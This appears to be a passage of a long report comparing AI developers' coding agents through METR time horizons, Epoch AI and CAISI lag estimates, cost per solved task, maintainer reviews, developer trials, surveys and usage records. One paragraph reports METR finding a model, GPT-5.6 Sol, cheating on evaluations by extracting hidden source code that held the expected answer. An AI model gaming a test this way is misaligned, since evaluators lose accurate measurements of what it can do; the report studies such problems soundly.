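With β = 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. An agent with T₅₀ = 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours and would complete about 35% of 24-hour tasks. Two developers' models can have the same 50% horizon but different 80% horizons if their curves have different slopes. A company that can't check every change closely should care more about the 80% horizon.

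METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The human times come from people who are new to the material, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knew the booking service could do Task B faster than they could, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do two hours of that employee's work.

### When models outgrow the tasks

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in March, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally. The test set had 19 tasks that should take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them.

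In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model that could do week-long jobs might score about the same on METR's tasks as one that could only do two-day jobs.

Choices in the analysis also matter more for the strongest models. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older ones by less. The larger task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. The ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's therefore fell by more than a quarter without any change to either model.

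Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) found more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR concluded that Sol's horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating attempts, so anyone comparing Sol with Opus 5 on this measure would first have to decide how to handle them.

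The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and that a plausible systematic error in the times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version.

An error in the human times shifts every model's horizon in roughly the same direction, so it distorts a comparison between developers less than it distorts any single horizon. A reply from METR's side to the critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues along these lines that differences between models are generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the shared tasks. This is persuasive for models well inside METR's range, but the same reply accepts that Opus 4.6's horizon was beyond what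 METR could measure accurately.

The same ratio between two horizons can also reflect very different gaps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model with a 30-minute horizon may therefore be only slightly better than one with a 3-minute horizon, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement. The leading models all have horizons longer than 30 minutes, so this mainly affects comparisons with older or smaller models.

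In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

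METR has also compared strong models without relying on a time horizon. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one task, which involved training a small language model faster on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. This is useful evidence about two models from the same developer, but it doesn't measure the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI or Google.

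### Gaps in months

Analysts often state a gap as a delay: how long ago did the leading model reach the level that the follower has now? With time horizons, the conversion is

lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon)

METR estimated in January that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so a model with half the leader's horizon is a little over four months behind. At that rate, Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans nearly 16 months of progress.

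The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. That date was an average of four months earlier. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, rather than within the margin of error, the average gap rose to six months.

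The choice of rule changes how far behind Kimi K2.6 appears to be. It came out on 20 April 2026 and has an index score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by the stricter rule Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. If the uncertainty is wide enough to treat Kimi K2.6 as level with every model released before February, the delay is about two and a half months.

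The same gap looks larger in points than in months. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points and compared it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out eight and a half months apart, about twice the four-month delay. Progress comes in jumps, so a follower just short of the last jump can look close or far behind, depending on whether the gap is measured in months or points.

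CAISI does something similar with a method from educational testing, in which models are students and benchmark tasks are exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 more points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time. But a single ability score averages over the very different results on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench.

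CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results showed it matching Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Most of that six-month difference comes from the choice of benchmarks, since CAISI included private ones. *How far behind are open models?* likewise found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

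Epoch AI also warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, because of this pattern and because closed developers don't always release their best models. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

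### Coding compared with other skills

GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, is a good test case because several institutions examined it. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cybersecurity ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But on PortBench, it found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that GLM-5.2 was about three months further behind on longer cybersecurity exercises than on narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the longer exercises.

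Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has later figures for two other skills. In October, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. In September, open-weight models were about 7 months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Skill | Model | Tested by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months |
| Private coding benchmark | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | More than 4 months |
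| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 4 months |
| Long cybersecurity exercises | GLM-5.2 | AISI | 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Best open-weight models | Epoch AI | 7 months |

This is little evidence that open-weight models are further behind in coding than in other skills. Their lag seems to depend more on whether the test is public and how long its tasks are. In the RepoFactory paper, GLM-5.2 slightly outscored GPT-5.5, which was then less than two months old, on all the public coding benchmarks in the opening table.

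The gap has even reversed on web pages that people judge by eye. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint test by AISI and CAISI found the same model far behind the leading US models at attacking computer systems.

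The evidence does suggest that Google is weak in coding specifically. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to the best in general ability, scoring 156.6 on Epoch AI's overall index against 158.2 for GPT-5.5, a difference well within the margin of error. But it was much worse than GPT-5.5 at building whole programs. It scored 12 points lower on NL2Repo-Bench and passed less than half as many checks on Mercor's business applications. Gemini 4 may have changed this.

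*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed those two models at the top of the overall index in November, though neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Their index scores are weak evidence about Task B, for the same reason that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was.

### Cost per solved task

A customer may prefer a weaker model if it is cheap enough. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the cost per solved task, including failed attempts, is c/p.

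CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on the tasks that both solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The comparison leaves out failed attempts, so it understates the cost of a model that fails often. CAISI also excluded PortBench because the benchmark's scoring method didn't fit the cost calculation.

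Whether DeepSeek or GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper for an agent depends on the discount for rereading text the provider has just processed. DeepSeek cost $1.74 per million new input tokens, $0.0145 per million reread tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 respectively. At these prices, a run in which an agent reads 120,000 new tokens, rereads 7 million tokens of history and writes 35,000 costs $0.43 with DeepSeek and $0.77 with GPT-5.4 mini. Without the discount, the same run costs $12.51 with DeepSeek and $5.50 with GPT-5.4 mini.

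A model with a lower benchmark score can solve more tasks than a higher-scoring one on the same budget if its attempts are cheaper. Suppose a strong model solves 80 percent of tasks at $4 an attempt, and a cheap one solves 40 percent at $0.50. A budget of $4 per task covers one attempt by the strong model or eight by the cheap one. If the attempts are independent and a test reliably identifies a correct solution, the cheap model solves 1 − 0.6⁸ = 98 percent of tasks.

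Attempts at the same task aren't independent, though. On tasks near GPT-5's two-hour time horizon, METR found that GPT-5 solved a third every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the cheap model always solves 25 percent of tasks, never solves 45 percent, and solves the other 30 percent half the time. Its average is still 40 percent, but with eight attempts at each task it solves only about 55 percent, so the strong model does better.

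The comparison also depends on whether the budget is set in tokens or dollars. In the IDE-Bench tests, Claude Opus 4.5 nearly tied with GPT 5.1 Codex Max but used almost five times as many tokens per successful run. A limit of 500,000 tokens, well below Opus's average and well above Codex Max's, would probably have given OpenAI a clear win. A dollar limit would have had a different effect because the models' prices differed.

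For Task B, paying a programmer to review the result may be the largest cost, since no available test reliably shows that every appointment is right. If each review costs $20, the strong model in the example costs ($4 + $20)/0.8 = $30 per solved task, and the cheap one costs ($0.50 + $20)/0.4 = $51.25. Without reviews, they would cost $5 and $1.25.

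## What happens in real software work

People who review code for real projects often reject changes that pass a benchmark's tests. To find out how often, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing framework). They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks from their own projects and decided whether they would merge each one.

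Five models from 2024 and 2025 produced the solutions, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR also included 47 human solutions that the projects had merged at the time. It didn't tell the maintainers where any solution came from.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human solutions. On average, they judged the human solutions to be about 90 percent of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals were probably matters of taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model with solutions accepted on 34 percent of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50 percent.

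On this adjusted scale, models scored an average of 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, and maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the solutions that had passed the tests. The baseline comes from 47 solutions, so it has a standard error of about 7 points. Even if the true baseline were 54 percent, the adjusted gap would still be about 17 points.

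Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or had bugs that the tests missed. Others broke other parts of the project. Many worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Newer models had fewer serious faults. On many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's passed, with poor code quality as their only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

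Models with similar test scores can also fare differently with reviewers. The table gives the number of solutions that passed the tests and METR's estimates of each model's 50% time horizon, based on either the test results or the maintainers' judgments.

| Model | Solutions that passed the tests | Horizon, judged by tests | Horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
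| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 passed almost as many tests as Sonnet 4.5, but it did no better with the maintainers than the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The time horizons are rough estimates because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate.

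METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a programmer whose code is rejected for bad style usually corrects it and resubmits. Better instructions would probably have fixed many of the problems. But METR also helped the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

The tasks were also small. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, while the 18 harder tasks in an earlier review by METR (2025) involved changes averaging more than 500 lines. A reviewer would have far more to object to in Task B.

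Cognition has since built a benchmark on the same idea, FrontierCode, which it published in June. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours on its tasks. For each task, a maintainer of the project wrote grading criteria covering six areas, including whether the change breaks existing features. This could make it easier to apply the maintainers' standards to new models. Cognition also sells the coding tools Devin and Windsurf, so a test by somebody without a product would be more convincing.

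### Timing programmers with and without AI

An agent whose work needs correcting can still save time, and METR has run two randomised trials to measure whether AI does so. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, and the developers recorded how long each took. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed AI had saved them time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

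That result applies to the tools of early 2025, before agents such as Claude Code were widely used. METR (2026) began the second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial: 10 who had taken part in the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
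| Second trial: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR still thinks AI probably made developers faster by early 2026. It thinks the trial underestimated the effect because more developers now refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more of them from taking part. Of the developers who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

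Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 15 percent of the total time, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR's data had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. Others wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other, so the two versions of a task weren't always equally good.

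*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates how far selection bias could have lowered the measured speedup. The reanalysis starts from an overall speedup of 6 percent, which rises to 20 percent under assumptions that deliberately favour AI. The 20 percent figure is a guide to the possible size of the bias, not a best guess, but it is well below the gains that many developers report.

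The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended jobs were also left out because they were hard to describe in advance, even though AI might have helped most with them. The participant thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

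Neither trial can show which company's model is best, because both compared AI with no AI. A trial that randomly assigned one of two coding products to each task would address that question directly. It would also avoid the worst of the selection problem, since nobody would have to work without AI.

### What people say they gain

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they produce much larger estimates of AI's effect. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work, and the median answer was that it made them three times as fast. When METR asked how AI had changed the value of what they produced, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

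People can work faster without a matching increase in the value of what they produce if they spend the time they save on things that weren't worth doing before. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard quickly, although the project hardly needs one.

There are reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 30 percent in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Most respondents were not participants in that trial and did different work, so both results could be true. But METR's employees, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

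Surveys by AI companies have similar weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its employee survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. The surveys in the reports accompanying Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

Counting merged code instead of asking people creates a different problem. In an online discussion, METR's Thomas Kwa and several readers considered how far faster coding can raise total output when other work limits it. If coding takes a share s of a programmer's time and becomes k times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, the programmer's overall speed rises by a factor of

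1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If half the time goes on coding and coding becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.8 times as fast. The overall speedup can never exceed 2, however fast the agent codes. In Task B, the company still has to decide what should happen to old appointments, check the conversion and warn its customers. A company that merges eight times as much code is therefore probably doing much less than eight times as much useful work.

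### How long agents work alone

Companies with coding products can use their usage records to measure how agents do in ordinary work, without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic published some of these records in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

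Only one in a thousand unattended stretches lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter. At the time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts nearly five hours. Anthropic concluded that agents could handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

That conclusion may be right, but METR measures its horizons in human working time. An agent that works about seven times as fast as a person would finish five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Users also have good reason to stop at a point where the agent would succeed only half the time.

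Frequent interruptions don't necessarily mean that an agent is doing badly. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), new users interrupted Claude in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Yet experienced users let the agent act without asking permission in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for mistakes. However, Anthropic couldn't distinguish real work from tests designed to make a model misbehave.

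Default settings also affect these records. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would approve safe actions and block risky ones by default on most plans. As a result, agents will run longer between interruptions even if the model hasn't improved.

OpenAI has published more about whether agents' work succeeds. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that, in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. A November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how many tasks OpenAI researchers' agents completed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

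| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, though OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The success rate also varied greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79 percent of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users, which are closer to Task B. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and left out those whose outcome was unclear.

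The October figures are lower than time horizons might suggest. On METR's curve, with the slope used earlier, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 64 percent of six-hour tasks. METR estimated a horizon that long for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, but in October OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, using newer models. Part of the difference comes from what counts as success. A researcher may interrupt an agent that would have finished, perhaps because the plan has changed, and nobody can do that in METR's tasks. But real tasks also leave out details that METR's tasks specify.

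Google DeepMind found that about 88 percent of its code changes in October 2026 still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Earlier in the year, Google had announced that AI generated three-quarters of its new code, which human developers then reviewed, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The two figures are compatible, because an agent can write every line of a change that a person planned and corrected. The 88 percent figure doesn't show how much help each change needed, since a one-sentence correction and a day of rewriting would both count.

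The difference between DeepMind's figure and OpenAI's 35 percent also doesn't measure how far Google lags behind OpenAI. DeepMind counted code changes, most of which may be short, while OpenAI counted research tasks of a given length. The companies also define human involvement differently.

Their conclusions about the pace of research are just as hard to compare. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. METR, which was given unusual access to Anthropic, reached a different conclusion there. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.

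That might suggest Anthropic's agents help its researchers more than Google's help theirs. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Faster progress can also come from more computing power or better research ideas.

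### How much of the code survives

None of these records shows what happened to the code after the session. SWE-chat's survival rate of 59 percent comes closest, but it covers the code only up to the user's commit. Cursor has published the relative change in survival after live training, but not the rate itself.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to combine Claude Code's usage logs with GitHub data on what a team produced, so that an analyst can compare long unattended sessions with closely supervised ones. But code from long sessions might survive better only because people leave agents alone on easier tasks. Code that survives can also become harder to change, as it did in SlopCodeBench.

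### Popularity as evidence

Developers of AI models often cite the number of people who use their coding products. These numbers partly reflect quality, because programmers notice when an agent wastes their time, but many programmers don't choose their agent. Suppose 1,000 programmers use two equally good products. The employers of 600 have signed contracts for the first, and the other 400 choose for themselves and split evenly between the two. The first product then has 80 percent of the market, although it is no better than the second.

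Employers also influence how much people use agents. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55 percent of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. A team with a target like that will use whatever agent it has. Price and usage limits matter too. A programmer who reaches Claude Code's limit may finish the day in Codex without considering it the better tool.

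Survey results also depend on who responds. Half of the respondents to METR's 2026 survey regularly used Claude Code, but METR found many of them through GitHub, X and its employees' contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it e-mailed took part. The share using Claude Code is useful for interpreting that survey but is weak evidence about programmers in general.

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than enthusiasm because customers have to keep paying. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. But these figures cover everything the companies sell, not just coding tools, and a company short of computing power can lose sales to a competitor with a weaker model.

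Choices that go against price and convenience are more informative. Google's engineers normally use the company's own Gemini, but Google has let some DeepMind teams use Claude Code as well. TechSpot reports that this caused friction among employees. People who have free access to one model but ask for a competitor's presumably find the competitor's better at something. This supports the view that Google lagged in coding, but the reports don't show how many people use Claude Code or for which tasks, so the size of the gap is unclear.

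An editor that offers several companies' models, such as Cursor, allows a fairer comparison because the harness stays the same when the user changes the model. OpenAI's models had 5 percent of Cursor's traffic in August 2026, but Cursor decided which model users saw first, the models differed in price, and programmers who preferred OpenAI's models could already have moved to Codex.
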